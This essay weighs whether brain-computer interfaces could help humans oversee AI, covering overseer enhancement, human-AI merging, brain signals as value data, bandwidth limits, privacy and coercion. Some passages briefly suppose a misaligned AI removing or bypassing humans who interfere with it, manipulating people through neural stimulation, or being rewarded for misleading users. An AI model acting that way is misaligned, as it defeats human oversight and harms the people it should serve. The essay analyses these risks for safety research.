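The case for enhancement is that people who think better will judge AI better. niplav's essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* collects arguments on both sides. The possible gains it lists include looking up facts during a conversation, holding about 11 items in mind instead of 7, and sending someone a whole mental model instead of explaining it.

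The best-known advocate of merging with AI is Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink. *AI as IA* (2025) summarizes the reasoning that progress in AI will make people obsolete unless they augment themselves by merging with it. Musk thinks the main obstacle is bandwidth, because fingers are too slow for communicating with a computer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said a merge is probably the best outcome available, because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict. Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, a BCI company that raised $252 million, according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). OpenAI is an investor, and its *Investing in Merge Labs* presents BCIs as a more direct way for people to express what they want.

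Burns's *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* examines whether BCIs could allow real-time oversight and faster intervention within five years. Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock* (2026) argues that people can constrain AI from outside for a few more years, but that only "alignment-by-integration", which couples human values and intentions directly to the machine, will last. In Pugnet's proposal, BCIs would let people and machines exchange more information, supply training data about values, and reveal how the brain works so that developers could build AI to the same design.

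In 2021, researchers sketched the third route, which uses brain signals as data. Someone answering questions for half an hour would produce far more data with a BCI than with a keyboard alone. Developers could train a model to imitate brain activity as well as words, supplement a debate judge's verdict with the judge's decoded reactions, or use brain recordings to narrow down which values fit a person's behavior.

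In January 2023, 16 researchers spent two hours comparing such ideas. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, they thought that the technologies most likely to help with AI alignment were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. These were quick group rankings, but they fit the state of the evidence:

| Route | Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
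| Enhancement | The device improves memory or attention | Some, for word lists in patients with epilepsy |
| Enhancement | The gain carries over to judging AI advice | Apparently untested |
| Enhancement | Healthy evaluators can use the device before AI outgrows them | None |
| Merging | The device exchanges information faster than hands, eyes and ears | For output, one implant user slightly exceeded typical cursor speed; for input, none |
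| Merging | The person understands the AI better as a result | Apparently untested |
| Merging | The person can still overrule the AI | Apparently untested |
| Brain data | The device detects a person's reactions | Some, for broad states such as alertness and anxiety |
| Brain data | Decoded approval is closer than stated approval to what the person would endorse on reflection | Apparently untested |
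| Brain data | An AI trained on it behaves better | Apparently untested |

### Ten bits a second

The bandwidth argument assumes that people have much more to communicate than their hands or mouths can convey. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, dispute this. They measured how much information people use in a task by counting only differences that affect the result. A fast typist writes two words a second, and English carries about one bit per character because so much of it is predictable:

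2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second

Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit of about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor memorizes a scrambled Rubik's cube before putting on the blindfold and solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so memorizing one means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Most of the other tasks gave similar rates, although the estimates for reading ran from 28 to 45. The senses, by contrast, collect about a billion bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits a second, which a telephone could handle.

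External devices are still much slower than that. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people conveyed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second with the BCI and about 5 to 6 with a mouse.

Zimmer (2024) reported in the New York Times that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include reviewing an AI's advice. Sauerbrei objected, however, that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, which would make the rate vastly higher. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimated an even lower limit of 3 to 4 bits a second for selecting and prioritizing information.

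Matt Angle, chief executive of Paradromics, makes another criticism in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He points out that a slow stream of decisions can still require high-resolution recording, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short license plate. That is a good reason to build better implants for patients. But Angle, whose company sells BCIs, also concedes that if the low estimates are correct, they undermine the idea that people are limited by slow input and output.

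People may still have a faster inner stream of ideas that never reaches behavior. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) treats this as an open question because all the estimates come from people using ordinary bodies, but expects diminishing returns from extra electrodes. A device may record an enormous amount of brain activity and decode some of it, but the person still has to form an intention, recognize the decoded version as theirs and confirm it.

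### What an overseer has to take in

Suppose an AI proposes a liver policy in a 25,000-word report. At one bit per character, the report contains about 125,000 bits, while the evaluator's choice between that policy and a rival takes one bit. Reading the report would take about three and a half hours at 10 bits a second, or 46 minutes at 45. Input speed therefore matters far more than output speed, but the eyes already deliver much more information than people can use, so an implant that delivered more would run into the same limit. Input devices also have a poor record. Zheng and Meister report that, after decades of work on electrode arrays for the eye, all the patients who received them remained legally blind.

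Even if people could read much faster, they could read only a small fraction of what AI systems can produce. If 1,000 agents each write a 500-word page every minute, together they produce about 42,000 bits a second. Someone reading at 45 bits a second could cover about 0.1% of that, and doubling their speed would raise it to 0.2%. The *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* paper reports no known research on extending human oversight to such volumes. Selecting what people read, as debaters do for a judge, would help much more than increasing their reading speed.

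niplav makes a related argument about AI progress. If a BCI makes overseers twice as fast and AI systems then also become twice as fast, the advantage disappears. With AI speed doubling every year, a twofold gain for people would last one year and a tenfold gain about 3.3 years.

Faster intervention, one of Burns's aims, would help only in a narrow range of cases. A BCI might let an overseer stop an agent a few tenths of a second sooner. The overseer would still be too slow to stop an agent that can do harm in a hundredth of a second, and wouldn't need a BCI to stop one that takes a minute, because an ordinary button is fast enough. The overseer must also first notice that something is wrong, which usually takes much longer than pressing the button.

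### Whether faster input would improve foresight

Reading speed limits a forecast only if there is useful information that the forecaster doesn't have time to read. The evaluator who treated a 0.4% annual risk as the total over 25 years had already read the relevant number, so a calculator would have helped them more than an implant that let them read faster.

Reading more also doesn't help with every question. In the long-range forecasts, the border experts had presumably read far more about borders than the non-experts, but were no more accurate. If nobody knows whether an annual risk is 0.1% or 0.4%, there may be nothing to read that would settle it.

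Enhancement could also improve foresight by helping people reason about what they already know, but the stimulation experiments measured recall rather than reasoning.

### Brain signals as data about values

A brain signal might contain fewer random errors than a click. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy* describes unpublished work in which researchers at Synchron, another BCI company, detected a signal just before users selected the wrong option on a screen. A similar signal could reveal when evaluators choose an option by mistake. But people in the kidney experiments rarely went back to correct a choice, so such mistakes may be uncommon.

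Mistakes that evaluators share are a bigger problem, and a brain signal would probably contain them too. The evaluators who wrongly thought a robotic hand had grasped an object would presumably have felt approval. Even a perfect reading of that approval would measure what Lang and colleagues call the apparent value rather than the true value.

In the shopping study, people rated the misleading chatbot and the more honest one about equally until they learned what they had bought. Brain recordings made during the first rating would probably have shown that both groups were equally satisfied. Training on those recordings would have rewarded the misleading chatbot, just as training on the ratings would, and perhaps more efficiently, because each conversation would have supplied more data.

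Researchers also need a way to tell what a signal means. If they train a decoder on people's own ratings, it learns to predict those ratings, including the mistakes. If the decoded signal and the rating disagree, the data don't show which is closer to the person's values. Someone might feel disgust at a description of transplant surgery and still support a transplant policy on reflection. Jiang notes that a classifier may identify a preference before it becomes a position the person is willing to express. When people construct their preferences on the spot, there may be no settled preference to find.

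Supporters of this route reply that brain data could contain more information than a single rating. A recording might separate approval from disgust, amusement and excitement, which people find hard to report all at once. That could help an AI learn why someone dislikes an answer. A 2021 sketch of the idea left open whether brain data would work much better than ratings on a finer scale, such as 1 to 10. Someone would also have to decide how much disgust should count against approval, which is itself a value judgment.

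Decoding what evaluators believe might be more useful than decoding whether they approve. Lang and Forré's method requires knowing which flaws an evaluator noticed, and a brain recording could in principle reveal them. If the recording showed that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the object, developers could discount the approval. There is a very early hint that such decoding is possible. Scientific American reports that when a person with an implant played blackjack, some neurons responded to the value of each card and others tracked the total of the cards held. But a belief about that total is much simpler than beliefs about how a liver policy will affect thousands of patients.

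Researchers could test whether brain data is useful by repeating the shopping study while recording participants' brain activity. They would check whether brain activity during the first rating predicted the second rating better than the first rating alone did. For a value judgment, they could replace the second rating with the person's opinion after weeks of reflection.

### Too late, or too little

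Skeptics in AI safety argue that enhancement would have to reach many people before very capable AI arrives, and that the available methods probably won't reach enough people in time. Even if they did, enhanced people would keep up with AI for only weeks or months once it began to improve rapidly. A device implanted in an adult may also have limited effects, because many differences in cognitive ability arise during early brain development.

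The state of the technology supports the first part of this objection. According to Scientific American, roughly 90 people had received implants to control assistive devices in the two decades before November 2025, and no implanted BCI had approval for general clinical use. Meeting Burns's five-year timeline would require much faster progress, and surgery on healthy people would face further obstacles.

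The best reply to the skeptics is that a small improvement could matter a great deal, even if AI later outpaced it, if it helped people make a few early decisions well, such as whether a powerful system was safe to release. The skeptics accept this possibility, but the improvement would have to arrive before those decisions and add something to the AI assistance people already have. niplav adds that researchers trying to make AI more capable would use the same devices, so faster thinking might not favor safety.

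Merging with an AI would give it access to people's brains, which they shouldn't allow if they distrust it. If they have good reason to trust it, it could learn what they want by talking to them. niplav also argues that a misaligned AI would have a reason to remove or bypass any human who could interfere with its goals. On this view, merging makes AI safer only if the AI is already aligned.

Pugnet argues that outside control of AI will eventually fail, so people must integrate with AI while they can still set the terms. Even if outside control will fail, integration would work as oversight only if the human part could prevail when it disagreed with the AI. Nobody can yet test whether it could. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* says that empirical research on such integration remains infeasible because the technology is immature and the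 ethical problems are serious.

### Influence from the AI to the person

A brain-computer interface meant to convey human values to an AI could also let the AI influence the person. niplav warns that an AI able to stimulate the brain might take control of the person, since people have practice resisting manipulation through speech but not through direct stimulation of their neurons. A device that only records brain activity would prevent this direct form of control.

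AI could subtly influence people who use brain-computer interfaces, because it already helps turn brain signals into actions. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) predicts that the line between a user's intention and an AI's action will become almost invisible over time. Scientific American reports that one Neuralink volunteer who can't speak uses the chatbot Grok to suggest and draft replies. The ethicist Nita Farahany argues that a chatbot involved in everything a person communicates would influence what they say and gradually who they are.

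A brain-computer interface that relies on expectations about its wearer could also misreport an evaluator's verdict. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, imagines a headband that reads vague thoughts, uses expectations about what the wearer might say to turn them into instructions, and sends them automatically. Suppose an evaluator approves nine proposals in ten, and their brain activity on this occasion is twice as likely if they want to reject the proposal as if they want to approve it. A decoder that combines the two would calculate an 82% chance of approval (odds of 9 to 2) and report approval. Reporting the more likely verdict minimizes errors on average, but it could suppress the unusual rejections that oversight depends on.

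Asking the evaluator to confirm each verdict would largely fix this, but make evaluation somewhat slower. Angle describes the choice as a dial between agency and speed. For oversight, agency should usually come first, because a fast verdict is of little use if the AI supplied most of it.

### Privacy and coercion

An evaluator with a BCI could reveal much more than their verdict. Even scalp electrodes can show tiredness and anxiety. Scientific American cites a 2024 analysis of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies, nearly all of which had complete control over their users' data. Chile and four US states legally protect direct recordings of nerve activity, but ethicists worry that these laws don't cover what companies can infer by combining the recordings with other data.

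The privacy of evaluators' brain data matters for the quality of oversight as well as for the evaluators' rights. If an AI developer can see its evaluators' private doubts, it can replace the doubters, and evaluators who know this may try not to think critically. Processing the data on the device and sending only the confirmed verdict would reduce the risk. Farahany and colleagues also want developers to have a legal duty to act in users' best interests, as doctors do for patients, because AI can influence people even if their data never leave the device.

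Consent may be hard to guarantee. Bloomberg describes investors who expect people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Even if nobody forced them, evaluators could feel pressure to get implants if employers preferred people who had them. *AI as IA* notes that the American and Chinese militaries are reportedly considering BCIs for faster decisions, and soldiers may find it especially hard to refuse.

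### Whether an altered evaluator still speaks for the original person

Suppose an evaluator opposes the five-year cap on the liver score, then supports it after brain stimulation. If the stimulation helped them remember an argument they had forgotten, the new judgment may be closer to what they would have concluded with more time. If it made them less concerned about young patients, it has changed the standard they apply. Gordon and Seth conclude that enhancement implants raise questions about who people are and who they ought to be, questions that a list of practical benefits and risks can't settle.

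A change in someone's values doesn't by itself disqualify their judgment. Education and illness also change people's values, and we usually still treat those people as speaking for themselves. But education normally works through reasons a person can examine, whereas brain stimulation might change their conclusion without giving them a reason.

A device that changes an evaluator's judgment could also affect whether they endorse the change, so their endorsement isn't enough. It would be better to ask people beforehand which changes they would accept, then ask them again with the device off. They could also explain their new view to people without the device, who could judge whether the reasons are convincing. This would work for temporary stimulation, but if a device permanently changed the brain, switching it off would not restore the evaluator's original judgment.
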